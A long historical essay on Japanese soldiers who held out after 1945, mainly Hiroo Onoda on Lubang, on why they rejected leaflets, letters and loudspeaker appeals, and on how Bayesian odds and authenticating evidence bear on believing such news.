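# Human holdouts who disbelieved news that the world had changed

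## How scattered soldiers were told the war was over, and how a report is weighed

A holdout is a person who keeps acting as if the world had not changed, after someone has told them, or could have told them, that it had. The best known are Japanese soldiers of the Second World War. Japan surrendered in August 1945, but for the next twenty-nine years men from its army and navy kept turning up in the forests of the Philippines, New Guinea, Indonesia and the Pacific islands, a few of them still armed and, as they saw it, on duty. The most famous is Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant who stayed on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. Similar things happened to Japanese immigrants in Brazil, to the crew of a Confederate warship in 1865, and to explorers and prisoners returning from isolation. Lately they also happen with language models, whose training data end before people use them. In all these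 cases, news of a large change reached someone who had no easy way to check it.

The news of Japan's defeat went out in stages. On 15 August 1945 Emperor Hirohito told the nation by radio that his government had accepted the Allied terms. He did not use the word "surrender", as *Demobilization and Repatriation* points out, and conceded only that the war had "not necessarily developed" in Japan's favour. An imperial order to cease fire followed on 16 August. Japanese delegates signed the formal surrender in Tokyo Bay on 2 September. The same day, according to the newspaper report *Japanese Defeat*, Imperial headquarters relayed the first Allied orders to commanders in the field.

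*Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* gave General Douglas MacArthur the text of General Order No. 1, in which Japan's Imperial General Headquarters tells its commanders to make their troops stop fighting, lay down their arms and stay where they are. The troops in each region had their own Allied commander to surrender to: the US Army's Pacific command for the Philippines, the US Pacific Fleet for most of the small islands, and the Australians for the Solomons. Commanders passed the order down the chain of command, so a private whose officers were dead had nobody to receive it from.

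Many Japanese soldiers were hard to reach with news of the surrender. *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975* (Trefalt, 2003) cites Japanese repatriation service figures showing that Japan had about three and a half million soldiers and sailors overseas. In Burma most of them were in full retreat by the end of July, and small bands kept walking south-east long after the surrender because no order had reached them. In the Philippines the Allies had driven the Japanese into the mountains and then held only the places that mattered. They had bypassed many Pacific islands altogether. *Hirohito Issues Second "Cease Fire"* (1945), a New Zealand Press Association report, recorded Tokyo's warning to MacArthur that the cease-fire would need six days to take effect in China, eight on Bougainville and twelve in New Guinea, and that Tokyo could not foresee when the front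 line would hear. Members of the imperial family flew to the main fronts to vouch for the order in person.

### The code against surrender

Allied planners also worried that troops who heard of the surrender would refuse to accept or believe it, according to *The United States Marines in the Occupation of Japan* (Shaw, 1969). They worried because of how the Japanese forces had trained their men. The army's Field Service Code of January 1941 included an instruction to every soldier: "do not suffer the disgrace of becoming a prisoner". Instructors told men on the battlefield to keep one hand grenade back for themselves. In practice a soldier could only win or die, and his training included no plan for defeat.

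Instructors presented the rule against surrender as ancient samurai custom, but Trefalt shows that most of it was recent. Surrender became a crime under Japanese military law only in 1908. After the war with Russia of 1904–1905, the army did not court-martial returning prisoners, though many of their neighbours shunned them. The standard had hardened by 1932, when a Major Kuga, whom the Chinese had captured while he lay unconscious, killed himself on his release and became a national hero. During the Second World War, the government told prisoners' families that the men were dead.

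A soldier who thought of surrendering therefore had both his own side and the enemy to fear. An Allied report of 1944 found that 76 per cent of Japanese prisoners in the South-West Pacific expected execution or some other punishment if they ever went home. Most Japanese soldiers also believed that the Allies would torture or kill them, and Allied troops did kill some men who were trying to surrender. According to a wartime report by the US Office of War Information, fear of the Allies may have kept more soldiers fighting than shame did. On Guam, men in hiding still had good reason to fear patrols after the war. The hunt for them went on until 1948, and the island's Combat Patrol killed 117 and captured five, by the count in Guampedia's *WWII*.

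### Leaflets, loudspeakers and search parties

The most common way to reach soldiers in the forest was to drop leaflets from aircraft. The Allies had dropped surrender passes and copies of the Geneva Conventions throughout the war, so the leaflets announcing peace came from the same aircraft as those that had urged soldiers to desert. Results varied widely. In the mountains of northern Luzon, scattered fighting continued after American planes dropped the Emperor's appeal, and the New Zealand Press Association reported that military leaders were watching the area as a test of whether troops would obey him. On Guam, more than 1,200 Japanese had surrendered by 4 September 1945. Guampedia's *Japanese Stragglers on Guam* reports that many of them did so in response to leaflets and bullhorn broadcasts. Lieutenant Colonel Hideyuki Takeda and his troops on the same island had resisted these appeals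 for a year and laid down their arms only after the Emperor had spoken.

Later campaigns were more elaborate. In the early 1950s a US Navy plane scattered 12,000 pamphlets over Guam to reach perhaps ten men, while three search parties of police, officials and journalists went in on foot. The searchers left sealed plastic packets of Japanese newspapers, letters and photographs of present-day Japan where people had seen signs of the men, according to Naval Aviation News' *Come on, Fellows, Give up* (1952). Sometimes a comrade did the persuading. Two islanders harvesting breadfruit found Bunzo Minagawa on Guam in 1960, and within days he was helping officials talk his companion Ito out of hiding, according to the National Park Service's *The War in the Pacific*.

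Japan's Bureau of Repatriate Welfare, the agency that brought the troops home, did not seriously investigate the missing until 1950. Trefalt attributes the delay partly to the size of the job, with more than six million Japanese abroad and at least a fifth of the military records burnt, and partly to the military code. When a unit had made a last suicidal attack, officials assumed that every man had died as instructed. They recorded the date of the battle as the date of death, and several holdouts came home to find their own gravestones.

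Searchers also could not tell why a message got no response. Around 1965, after rumours of bearded men in loincloths on Vella Lavella in the Solomon Islands, someone dropped waterproofed leaflets over the island, and nobody came out. The men may have disbelieved the leaflets, but it is at least as likely that there were no men there.

### How many there were, and why they stayed

Historians usually call these men stragglers, and their counts differ. Trefalt puts the known total at about 65, more than fifty of whom returned between 1950 and 1960. Mike Dash History's *Final straggler* counts more than 120 between 1947 and 1974. Much of the gap probably comes from the starting date, since one group of 34 men on the island of Peleliu surrendered in April 1947, before the period Trefalt covers. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Repatriation of Overseas Japanese, 1945-1946* (2006) estimates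 that 4,000 were still at large in 1950, but it is a short bibliography and gives no source for the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, almost all of them died without being found. The last confirmed holdout, Teruo Nakamura, came out of the forest on the Indonesian island of Morotai in December 1974. Reports of others continued until 2005, but no search confirmed any of them.

The 65 holdouts were about one in 54,000 of the three and a half million men overseas. No whole army refused to believe the news, though the planners had feared this. A soldier who heard of the surrender from his own commander, with his unit around him, nearly always accepted it.

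The exceptions had different reasons for staying. Some, like the bands walking through Burma in the autumn of 1945, had never heard that the war was over, and any believable messenger could quickly have persuaded them to stop. Others, of whom Onoda is the standard example, had heard the news, often many times, and concluded that the enemy was lying. Still others believed the news but stayed hidden anyway. According to Mike Dash History, Shōichi Yokoi, who came out of the Guam jungle in 1972, had known since 1952 that the war was over but feared that his own army would court-martial him as a deserter. *Unexpected returns* (Trefalt, 2001), the thesis behind the book, mentions only men whom the news never reached and men who rejected it, which leaves out men like Yokoi. The book gives the motives as fear, shame and disbelief, singly or in combination, which fits the cases better.

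Lists of holdouts sometimes include two Japanese civilians who joined the communist guerrillas in Malaya in 1945 and laid down their arms only in 1989. They knew that Japan had surrendered and were fighting a different war, so the term hardly applies to them.

It is hard to tell which group a particular man belonged to. The evidence is mostly what the men told reporters after returning to a country that wanted an explanation, and Trefalt warns that such accounts may have been partly an effort to shape a public image. A man could also move from one group to another over the years, or half believe the news that the war was over.

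### Weighing one leaflet

Some soldiers heard that the war was over and did not believe it. Whether they were irrational depends on how strong a leaflet is as evidence, and there is a standard way to work that out.

Take a soldier in northern Luzon who picks up one of the August leaflets. Write W for the claim that the war is over and L for the event that he finds this leaflet. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how far L should move him:

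$$\frac{P(W \mid L)}{P(\text{not } W \mid L)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(L \mid W)}{P(L \mid \text{not } W)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning how likely he thought peace was, relative to continued war, before he saw the leaflet. The second is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the message is if its content is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives his new odds. (The rule follows from writing out Bayes' theorem once for W and once for its opposite, then dividing; the overall probability of finding the leaflet cancels.)

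To use invented numbers, a soldier might think there is a 1 in 20 chance that Japan has surrendered, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the war is over, the Americans will almost certainly drop leaflets saying so, and he puts his chance of finding one at 0.9. But they might well drop the same leaflets to lure him out if the war is still on, and he puts his chance of finding one in that case at 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so finding a leaflet raises his odds to 1.5 to 19. The probability he gives to peace rises from 5 per cent to about 7. He stays in the mountains even though he has taken the leaflet seriously and done the sum correctly.

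Both inputs came from his training and his experience of the war. The prior was low because, as Trefalt argues, men who had learned that Japan would fight to the last could not imagine it surrendering. The ratio was close to 1 because of what may be called the deception hypothesis, the belief that an enemy or tester has made up a report of change to trick the hearer. A soldier who believes this expects announcements of peace whether or not the war has ended, so he learns little from one. The ratio can even fall below 1 if the leaflet is in clumsy Japanese and he thinks a forger is more likely than a real headquarters to write that way. He would then treat the leaflet as evidence that the war is still going on.

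A message can persuade the soldier only if the enemy could hardly have sent it. The chance of seeing it in wartime is roughly the chance that the enemy would try such a trick, multiplied by the chance that the trick would succeed. An authenticating feature, such as the presence of a commander the soldier knows, is hard for a deceiver to produce, so it lowers the second chance. Suppose the Luzon soldier finds a letter in his brother's handwriting that mentions a family matter. He might think the chance of finding such a letter is only 0.2 even if the war is over, but 0.002 if it is still on. The letter is then 100 times as likely in peacetime as in wartime, so his odds that the war is over rise from 1:19 to 100:19, a probability of about 84 per cent. A hundred more copies of the original leaflet would not have had this effect, because one printing press could have produced them all.

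A message can also be more convincing when nobody seems to have aimed it at the reader, because this lowers the first number, the chance that anyone is attempting a trick at all. On 1 January 1946, twenty soldiers living in a tunnel on Corregidor, the fortress island in Manila Bay, gave themselves up to an American serviceman. They had learned of Japan's surrender from a newspaper they found while collecting water. They apparently did not suspect a forgery, although a newspaper is easier to forge than a brother's handwriting.

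A holdout's decision to come out depends on what he stands to lose as well as on whether he believes the war is over. If it is over and he stays in hiding, he wastes another season. If it is not over and he walks out, he may lose his life and his family's good name. Suppose he considers the second loss nineteen times as bad as the first. Then he should come out only when the odds of peace are better than 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent, so the man with his brother's letter, at 84 per cent, should stay where he is. A man who expects his own army to shoot him as a deserter might stay hidden even if he were certain the war had ended. A newspaper in a plastic packet would not help him unless it gave him some reason to think he would be safe at home.

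## Hiroo Onoda on Lubang, 1944 to 1972

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, a 22-year-old second lieutenant, to Lubang, a forested island about thirty kilometres long south-west of Manila. He had worked for a trading company in occupied China until the army drafted him in 1942 and later picked him for the Nakano School. According to Trefalt, the school trained officers in guerrilla warfare, espionage and intelligence-gathering, and few people outside the army knew it existed until after the war. The school also taught propaganda, so Onoda probably knew more than an ordinary soldier about how armies fake messages to their enemies.

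The school's teaching on capture contradicted the Field Service Code, since the army forbade Nakano graduates to commit suicide. According to *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda*, a summary of his memoir in the volunteer-written encyclopedia h2g2, Onoda was even to consider letting the enemy capture him if he could then feed them false information. When his mother gave him the family dagger to kill himself with rather than be captured, he accepted it knowing that he would not use it.

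On 26 December, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi ordered Onoda to lead the Lubang garrison in guerrilla warfare and destroy the island's airstrip and pier before the Americans could use them. Before Onoda left, a general forbade him to kill himself. The general said it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens, we'll come back for you". Onoda was to keep leading as long as he had one soldier left, even if they had only coconuts to live on. The historian Glenn Barnett identifies the general as Akira Muto, chief of staff of the Fourteenth Area Army, while Damn Interesting (2005) and h2g2 say he commanded Onoda's division. The general's quoted words do not mention surrender, but Barnett and the US National Archives' *Onoda of the Jungle* (2023) report that Onoda's orders ruled it out.

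Unlike most Japanese soldiers, Onoda had detailed instructions for what to do after a defeat. They covered the possibility that the Americans might overrun Lubang and that he would then spend years cut off in the mountains until the army came back. When the Americans overran the island and years passed, he could take this as the plan going ahead. The army had also promised to fetch him without setting a deadline, so no delay could make him doubt the promise.

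By Barnett's account, the garrison had about 150 men under four separate commands, and Onoda could advise their officers but not give them orders. The officers stopped him from carrying out his demolitions. American troops landed at the end of February 1945, and most of the garrison died in hopeless charges or by suicide. The survivors split into small groups and went into the mountains. The veterans' site Together We Served gives the ages of Onoda's group: Corporal Shōichi Shimada was 30, Private First Class Kinshichi Kozuka 24, Private Yūichi Akatsu 22, and Onoda 23.

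Plenty of evidence survives of the attempts to reach these men. Japanese newspapers followed them from 1952, and officials described them to a parliamentary committee in 1959. There is much less evidence of why the men rejected the appeals. After coming home, Onoda set out his reasons in *No surrender* (1974), with the help of a ghostwriter, Shin Tsuda. According to Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, Tsuda later wrote that Onoda's answers had never satisfied him. Akatsu, the only other witness from inside the group, told Japanese officials in 1951 that the other three were convinced the war was still going on. He had left them in 1949, so his statement supports the memoir up to that year, and Onoda's own account is the only evidence of what he thought about later messages.

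### The leaflets of 1945

In October 1945 another group of soldiers killed a cow and found a note islanders had left them: "The war ended on August 15. Come down from the mountains!" According to Today I Found Out's *A Japanese Soldier Who Continued Fighting WWII*, the groups still at large discussed the note at length and decided it was Allied propaganda. They thought Japan could not have lost so soon after they had arrived. Somebody had also fired on one of the groups a few days earlier, which they did not believe would happen in peacetime.

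The men had never heard of the atomic bombs, so it was reasonable for them to doubt that Japan had been defeated so quickly. The gunfire was weaker evidence that the war was continuing, because they were armed and killing the islanders' cattle, and people could have shot at them for that in peacetime.

Near the end of the year, an aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita. Yamashita commanded the Fourteenth Area Army, so a genuine order would have come from the top of Onoda's chain of command in the Philippines. The four men studied the leaflet for signs of forgery. It cited a "Direct Imperial Order", and h2g2 reports that Onoda had never heard of such a thing and concluded that the leaflet was a fake. History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* adds that he thought it was full of errors and blamed the Americans for it.

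Neither fault was good evidence of forgery. The Emperor really had ordered his forces to cease fire on 16 August. Japan had never surrendered before, so a genuine order might well contain a phrase that a junior officer did not recognise. A foreign army printing Japanese leaflets in a hurry is likely to make mistakes whether or not their content is true, so the likelihood ratio for a misprint is close to 1. Onoda's training may have made things worse, because a man who knows what to look for in a forgery will also find more faults in a genuine document.

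Most of the other Japanese on Lubang left the mountains within a year or so of the surrender. Shigeo Kawano, the head of the Bureau of Repatriate Welfare, told the parliamentary committee that military operations after the surrender had rounded up most of the men in the interior. Some of the men caught in a 1946 sweep later formed a veterans' association, the Lubang Society, partly to find anyone still on the island. The men who left the mountains had presumably seen the same leaflets as those who stayed, but it is not clear how many came in because they believed the leaflets and how many were caught by patrols.

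### Akatsu's departure and the letters of 1952

Akatsu slipped away in September 1949, lived alone for six months, and gave himself up in March 1950. Later that year the remaining three found a note in which he said that friendly troops had met him when he left the jungle. According to Damn Interesting, they concluded that the enemy was forcing him to cooperate. According to h2g2, he also returned with a large search party and loudspeakers, but the appeals sounded to the three men like clumsy translations into Japanese.

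The men distrusted what Akatsu wrote because they regarded him as a deserter, and his captors could have dictated it. They had lived with him for four years, and he had walked up to the enemy and come back alive, which should have made him one of the most credible messengers they ever had. Onoda calls him a "weakling" in his memoir, according to HistoryNet. The men became more careful after Akatsu left, since he knew their habits and hiding places.

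Akatsu's surrender also made later messages easier for Onoda to explain away. Japanese officials learned the names of the other three men from Akatsu, which is how their families found out they were alive. But to Onoda, an enemy who had captured Akatsu could have learned the same names and looked up the same families, so a letter with the right names in it might not have come from home.

The letters came in February 1952, at a bad time. On 12 January, Filipino police investigating a murder on Lubang had cornered the three men, who fought them for more than an hour, according to the newspaper *Mainichi*. One policeman died and the men escaped. Five weeks later Nobuhiko Jimbō, a former colonel, set out from Japan with letters from the families of missing soldiers. Filipinos thought well of him because he had helped to save Manuel Roxas, a leading politician, from execution by the Japanese,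 and their army lent him aircraft and loudspeakers. Trefalt describes him flying so low over Lubang that his wingtips almost touched the trees, while he shouted to the soldiers in a mixture of Japanese and English to go down to the villages. He dropped the letters, some with family photographs, along with leaflets about the surrender. In the letters, mothers begged their sons to come home while they were still alive to see them.

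Onoda, Shimada and Kozuka read the letters from their families, looked at the photographs and decided that it was a trick. They had been in a gun battle with the police the month before, and the voice calling to them from the air, partly in English, probably made them more suspicious. The police found no trace of the men and concluded that they had crossed to the neighbouring island of Mindoro. When relatives asked to come and search in 1953, the Philippine government refused them visas because it could not protect them from the Huks, communist rebels it was then fighting.

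The men also found a Japanese newspaper containing an article about themselves. They called it "poisoned candy", meaning bait left by the Americans. h2g2 dates the find to the time of Akatsu's return, but it may well have been later, because the Japanese press took little interest in the Lubang soldiers before the gun battle of January 1952.

### Shimada's death and the voices of relatives

In June 1953 Shimada was shot in the leg during a fight with some fishermen. The other two nursed him for months until he could walk again, but he stayed gloomy. Onoda recalled him talking to himself and staring at photographs of his family, possibly the ones dropped from the aircraft the year before.

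Shimada died on 7 May 1954. In Onoda's account, the three men were drying fruit in a remote valley when Onoda saw somebody approaching and fired twice. He and Kozuka took cover, but Shimada for some reason stayed on his feet and was shot in the head. Onoda thought the strangers were an American search party. Many years later he realised they had been Filipino soldiers training on the island. A comrade's death under fire must have been about as convincing a sign of war as the men could get, even though Onoda, by his own account, had fired first.

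Japanese officials came from Manila and Tokyo and exhumed the body. They burned it on the beach at night, with a Japanese flag on the pyre, hoping the two survivors would see it. In June Onoda's elder brother and Kozuka's younger brother arrived with an escort of twelve soldiers and eight civilians. They called through megaphones and played old Japanese war songs on a gramophone. Nobody came out, and by 17 June the party was back in Japan.

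Onoda later admitted that he had heard the calls clearly and read the leaflets carefully. According to Trefalt's summary of his memoir, the messages contained an uncanny amount of correct detail about the two families, and the voices sounded like the men's relatives. Onoda took this to mean that the Americans were getting better at deception. He also thought they would go to so much trouble only if the Japanese army was getting closer.

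Onoda rejected a leaflet in 1945 because it contained mistakes, and later rejected a set of appeals because they were so accurate. Since he took both as signs of forgery, he had no way left to recognise a genuine message. His belief that the Americans were desperate misled him even more, because it led him to read a well-prepared appeal as a sign that the war was going well for Japan.

Onoda did have some grounds for caution. A voice heard through trees and a megaphone is easier to imitate than one heard up close, and his real brother might have been a prisoner reading from a script. Onoda could have checked who was speaking by risking his life to get close enough to see the man's face, but he still would not have known whether his brother was speaking freely.

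Officials collecting the bones of the war dead in the Philippines dropped more leaflets on Lubang in early 1958. The next big search came after someone shot a Filipino labourer dead on the island on 2 February 1959. In his memoir, Onoda describes firing at a figure on a ridge and hearing a cry. Japanese newspapers blamed the two holdouts. In Japan, 300,000 people signed a petition asking the Philippine president to spare them, and parliament unanimously called for their rescue. One member, Harue Yamashita, suggested in committee that the searchers wear rags and live in the jungle for a while to avoid frightening the men. Akatsu told the same committee he believed that Onoda and Kozuka had known since 1954 that the war was over and stayed hidden for fear of punishment, though he had not seen either of them for almost ten years.

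The two brothers went back to Lubang with loudspeakers, officials and dozens of Filipino helpers, and searched until the end of November. Onoda remembered telling Kozuka that the Americans were starting "another one of their fake rescue operations". Kozuka said it was a nuisance, and the two men moved to the south of the island to get out of earshot of the loudspeakers. In 1945 they had examined the appeals for faults, but by this time they assumed in advance that the messages were fake.

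### Newspapers and a radio

The searches then stopped for almost thirteen years. On 11 December 1959 the Bureau of Repatriate Welfare ruled that both men must have died of wounds in 1954. The Japanese government ignored press reports in 1960 and 1962 that blamed Japanese holdouts for new attacks on Lubang.

Some news reached the two men anyway. Search parties had left newspapers behind, and around 1958, by Barnett's dating, the men stole a transistor radio and batteries from a farm hut. They could sometimes pick up distant programmes in Japanese. Like the newspaper that persuaded the twenty soldiers on Corregidor, these broadcasts were not meant for holdouts. They did not persuade Onoda and Kozuka, because the men expected a Japanese defeat to look different.

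According to h2g2, Onoda and his men reasoned that the war could not end while a single Japanese person was still alive. They heard living Japanese people on the radio, so they concluded that Japan had not been defeated and the war must still be going on. Barnett reports that they also took news of Japan's prosperity as proof that Japan was winning. Their logic was sound but their premise was false, and ordinary news from Japan could not correct it, because every report of trains, factories or elections was further evidence that the Japanese had survived. When the men heard that the Americans were doing badly in Vietnam, they took this too as a sign that the enemy was in trouble.

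The men believed much of what they read and heard, and attributed the parts that contradicted their beliefs to enemy editing. Onoda writes in his memoir, as History Hit reports, that by 1959 he and Kozuka had so many fixed ideas that they could no longer take in anything that did not fit. He made this judgement in 1974, looking back, and it does not prove that he noticed at the time.

### Gunfire on the island and agreement in the camp

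The men weighed the leaflets and broadcasts against what they saw for themselves, which included a good deal of shooting. They stole food, killed cattle and shot at people, and the police came after them. Every year at harvest time they burned piles of drying rice, partly to intimidate the farmers and partly, Barnett writes, as a beacon to any passing Japanese ship. Over the decades they killed about thirty islanders. Any village under such attack would have sent for armed men, and to the holdouts those men looked like an occupying enemy.

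Invented numbers can illustrate Onoda's mistake. Suppose he thought patrols would shoot at him in nine months out of ten if the war was on, but in only one month out of a hundred if it was over. A month with shooting would then be ninety times as likely in wartime as in peacetime, and would outweigh many leaflets saying the war had ended. But police also shoot at armed raiders in peacetime, perhaps in eight months out of ten. With that figure, a month with shooting is only 9/8 times as likely in wartime, so he should have learned almost nothing from it. To see this, he would have had to consider that he might be causing the shooting himself. The Huk rebellion gave soldiers in the Philippines another reason to be out with rifles, at least until 1954, and he had no way of knowing about it at first.

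The men also examined each message together, three of them after Akatsu left and two after 1954. Their agreement must have been reassuring, but agreement among several people is better evidence than one person's opinion only if they made up their minds separately. These men had been through the same war and were reading the same leaflets. Onoda was the only officer and the only one trained in intelligence, so the others had good reason to defer to him when he called something a forgery. Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) describes his memoir as an account of how he convinced both himself and his companions that the appeals were enemy ploys. Their agreement was therefore not independent evidence that he was right.

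The group had also lost anyone who might have argued that the war was over. Akatsu had had enough, but he left without telling the others, and they discounted whatever he told them afterward because he had deserted. Shimada may have been wavering, but Onoda mentions only his low spirits and the photographs, which could mean just that he missed his family. Only Kozuka remained with Onoda. A veteran who had known both men in the Philippines remembered Kozuka as impulsive and aggressive and Onoda as careful. Onoda writes that he was most active as a guerrilla during his eighteen years with Kozuka.

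Either Onoda or Kozuka would have found it hard to raise a doubt. A man who decided that the war was over would have had to walk out alone towards police who had already shot at him, or stay with a companion who now saw him as a deserter like Akatsu. After May 1954 he would also have had to accept that Shimada had died for nothing and that they had been killing farmers in peacetime. None of this comes from the memoir, in which the two men simply agree, but it may help explain why they agreed for so long.

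### Kozuka's death and the search of 1972

On 19 October 1972 Onoda and Kozuka set fire to a field near the village of Tilik and began going through the farmers' bags. They usually expected to have fifteen minutes before the police arrived. This time a farmer had run for help at the first shot, and three policemen arrived in five minutes. It is not clear which side then fired first. Bullets hit Kozuka in the arm and then in the chest and head, and Onoda escaped into the jungle.

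Onoda wrote that Kozuka was already dead when Onoda crawled over to him. Filipino witnesses said that Kozuka died on the way to Tilik, and the pathologist found swallowed blood in his stomach, which supports their account. The difference is small, but this is one of the few claims in the memoir that can be checked against outside evidence.

The search that followed was the largest yet, with Philippine troops, police, Japanese officials and former comrades working in shifts from three parts of the island. They tried helicopters and an advertising balloon. A photograph on HistoryNet shows Kozuka's brother calling to Onoda on 23 October, the day after he viewed Kozuka's body in Manila. Onoda's brother Toshio came for the third time, and his sister Chie and eighty-three-year-old father came too. His father had angrily told reporters that Onoda would hardly come out now that Kozuka's death had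 shown him he would be shot.

Onoda heard his brother and sister over the loudspeakers, and according to h2g2 he was sure that the voices were real, though in 1954 he had thought they were false. He still believed the war was on. He decided that Japanese intelligence had organised the search as a cover, to win over the islanders and gather information before an invasion, and he hoped the searchers were learning things useful to the Emperor. Some months later he went back to the place where Kozuka had died and found a gravestone with a Japanese epitaph and fresh flowers, and a large Japanese camp close by. So many Japanese working in the open would have been hard to explain as an American trick.

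Onoda still believed that the Americans were doctoring the newspapers. He read the reports of Kozuka's death that the searchers had left for him and noticed that none of them mentioned Kozuka's thousand-stitch belt, a strip of cloth in which friends and relatives each sew one stitch to bring a departing soldier luck. He concluded that the Americans had removed any mention of the belt because they did not understand what it meant. A reporter might easily have left it out or never have heard of it. Onoda's conclusion also fit poorly with his belief that the Japanese were now running the search, since the searchers had left the newspapers.

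Onoda's father left him a haiku in which not even an echo answers his call in the mountains, and on 13 April 1973 his father asked the Bureau to end the search. Major Taniguchi, who had given Onoda his assignment in 1944, had also joined the search. Onoda knew from the newspapers that Taniguchi now sold books in Japan, but he did not believe the major had really become a civilian. Onoda reasoned that Taniguchi would have sent him new orders if the war were over. Since none had come, he took the bookselling to be a cover for secret war work.

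## Onoda's surrender in 1974, and whether he already knew

The searchers went home in April 1973 and left Onoda alone for the first time since he came to Lubang. He said later that Kozuka's death had halved his strength, and that he was most afraid of snipers, because a few men could now lie in wait for him. He also had a pile of newspapers to read. *残留日本兵とメディア* (永井, 2020), Hitoshi Nagai's study of how the Japanese press covered Onoda's return, finds that his certainty weakened in these months. He could see from the newspapers that the Filipinos had treated Kozuka's body with respect and that the two countries were on good terms. He still suspected propaganda, but he began to think the war might be over. *Asahi* reported in March 1974 that he had told Taniguchi he first thought of going home about a year earlier.

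### A man camping alone

Norio Suzuki was 24, had dropped out of university and had spent several years wandering across Asia. After reading about Kozuka's death, he told people that he wanted to find Onoda first, then a panda, and after that the Abominable Snowman. He landed on Lubang on 9 February 1974 and set up camp by a river in the hills on 16 February. Onoda saw him that day and hid near the camp for several days to watch him, suspecting that Suzuki might be a Filipino airman or have companions in the trees. Shortly before sunset on 20 February, Onoda walked up to him with his rifle levelled, ready to shoot.

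Onoda writes in his memoir that he might have fired if Suzuki had not been wearing thick woollen socks with his sandals. He thought an islander who could afford socks would also have had shoes. Suzuki turned round, saluted twice with shaking hands and spoke in polite Japanese, which convinced Onoda that Suzuki had grown up in Japan.

Onoda could tell from the socks that Suzuki was not an islander, but a Japanese man could still have been working for the enemy. Onoda explained his reasoning to the Japanese ambassador in Manila, who recorded it in a letter of 19 March 1974 that Nagai quotes. If a Japanese could camp out by himself while the local people looked on and left him alone, Onoda had reasoned, it was 99 per cent certain that the war was over. He would have to gamble on the last one per cent, and if he lost, he would have only his own judgement to blame.

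The large search parties could not have given Onoda this evidence. They came with loudspeakers, leaflets and armed Filipino soldiers. Everything they did was meant for him to notice, and he expected the same from an enemy. As far as Suzuki knew, no one was watching him. To stage the scene, the Americans would have had to leave a Japanese man in the open for days as bait and keep everyone on the island from bothering him.

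Suzuki was also much safer to approach than a search party, since he was unarmed and Onoda had him in his sights. Mike Dash History adds that a one-man expedition was so plainly absurd that Onoda did not feel threatened. Luck also played a part, because Suzuki came when Onoda already had doubts and no longer had a companion to share them with or hide them from. If Suzuki had camped in the same place in 1960, Onoda and Kozuka might well have shot him, whatever he was wearing.

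Suzuki told Onoda that the war was over and asked him to come back to Japan. Onoda was angry that anyone thought a simple statement would be enough after so many years. "No, I won't go back!" he answered. "For me, the war hasn't ended!" They talked on into the night and began to get along. Onoda said he would leave if a superior officer cancelled his orders, and he named Major Taniguchi. In the morning Suzuki asked whether he would really come down if such an order came, and Onoda said he would come out any time.

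He also let Suzuki take his photograph. He explained afterwards that he was sure Suzuki was Japanese but did not know who was behind him, and that the picture would sooner or later produce some reaction. Other people had always chosen what evidence to send him, and he had looked for the trick in it, but this time he chose the evidence himself. The Americans might forge a leaflet or coach a relative, but they would find it much harder to produce the officer who had briefed him in 1944 and have him stand close enough for Onoda to recognise.

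### Taniguchi's orders

The Japanese government sent Taniguchi to the Philippines as soon as it heard from Suzuki. The Philippine air force closed Lubang to outsiders, so the reporters who had crowded the island in 1972 had to wait in Manila. Taniguchi and Suzuki landed on 4 March and pitched a tent at Suzuki's old camp the next day. They left a message from Suzuki and a copy of the orders in the hills for Onoda to find. According to *Asahi*, Onoda read the copy and decided on the evening of 8 March to come down. He approached the tent the following evening, and Taniguchi read the orders aloud.

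The orders to Onoda had three parts. First, the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat activity in accordance with an imperial command. Second, the Special Squadron, Taniguchi's old intelligence unit, was relieved of all military duties. Third, the squadron's men were to stop their operations at once and report to the nearest superior officer. If they could find no officer, they were to contact the American or Philippine forces and follow their instructions.

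None of the three orders says that Japan had lost. Their text was no harder to forge than General Yamashita's surrender leaflet of 1945, and like the leaflet, they cited an imperial command. The difference was that Onoda knew the man reading them.

Taniguchi had no power to command anyone in 1974, because the army in whose name he spoke had not existed for decades. He had not been Onoda's direct superior even in 1944. Nagai points out that Onoda's direct superior then was Lieutenant General Shizuo Yokoyama, commander of the Eighth Division, who was dead by 1974. The orders worked because Onoda accepted Taniguchi as someone who could release him. The third order may have mattered most in practice, since it told him to give himself up to the enemy, which his earlier instructions had ruled out.

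Onoda's own accounts do not settle whether the orders changed what he believed or only freed him from a duty. At press conferences on 10 and 12 March, he told reporters that he had learned of Japan's defeat when Taniguchi gave him the order, and that he could never have left without an order. Yet he told the ambassador that on 20 February he had been 99 per cent sure the war was over. Those odds of 99 to 1 are well above the 19 to 1 that the cautious soldier in the earlier example needed before he would come out. Onoda risked showing himself to Suzuki, but stayed in the jungle for another seventeen days.

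The two statements can both be true, because a war can end without Japan losing it. Onoda and Kozuka had long assumed that a defeated Japan would have no living Japanese in it, so Onoda could have concluded from news of a prosperous Japan that the fighting had stopped, while still thinking his side had not lost. In that case, Taniguchi both told him who had won and released him from his obligation. But Onoda's belief had mostly changed before Taniguchi arrived, and he was staying on Lubang chiefly out of obligation. The newspaper *Yomiuri* took a similar view at the time, describing him in its 11 March headline as having waited for an honourable justification to come out.

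The searchers of 1972 and 1973 had mostly tried to convince Onoda that the war was over. Major Taniguchi had also joined that search, without bringing any orders, and Onoda had stayed hidden, though he may not have known Taniguchi was there. *Asahi* blamed the thirty wasted years on the lack of an order. This is probably too simple, because Onoda also had to trust the person who gave the order. In 1945 he had an order from the commander of the whole area army and decided it was fake.

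### Newspapers, a radio and a ghostwriter

Many people have doubted that Onoda needed Taniguchi to tell him the war was over. One is the historian Beatrice Trefalt, whom Fulloon interviewed for the Australian broadcaster SBS in *Mia's uncle bled to death. She wants to set the record straight* (2022). Trefalt said that Onoda later claimed not to have known, but that he had access to newspapers and was carrying a transistor radio. HistoryNet dates the theft of the radio to 1965, some years later than Barnett does. Even if HistoryNet is right, Onoda could have been listening for more than eight years before he met Suzuki.

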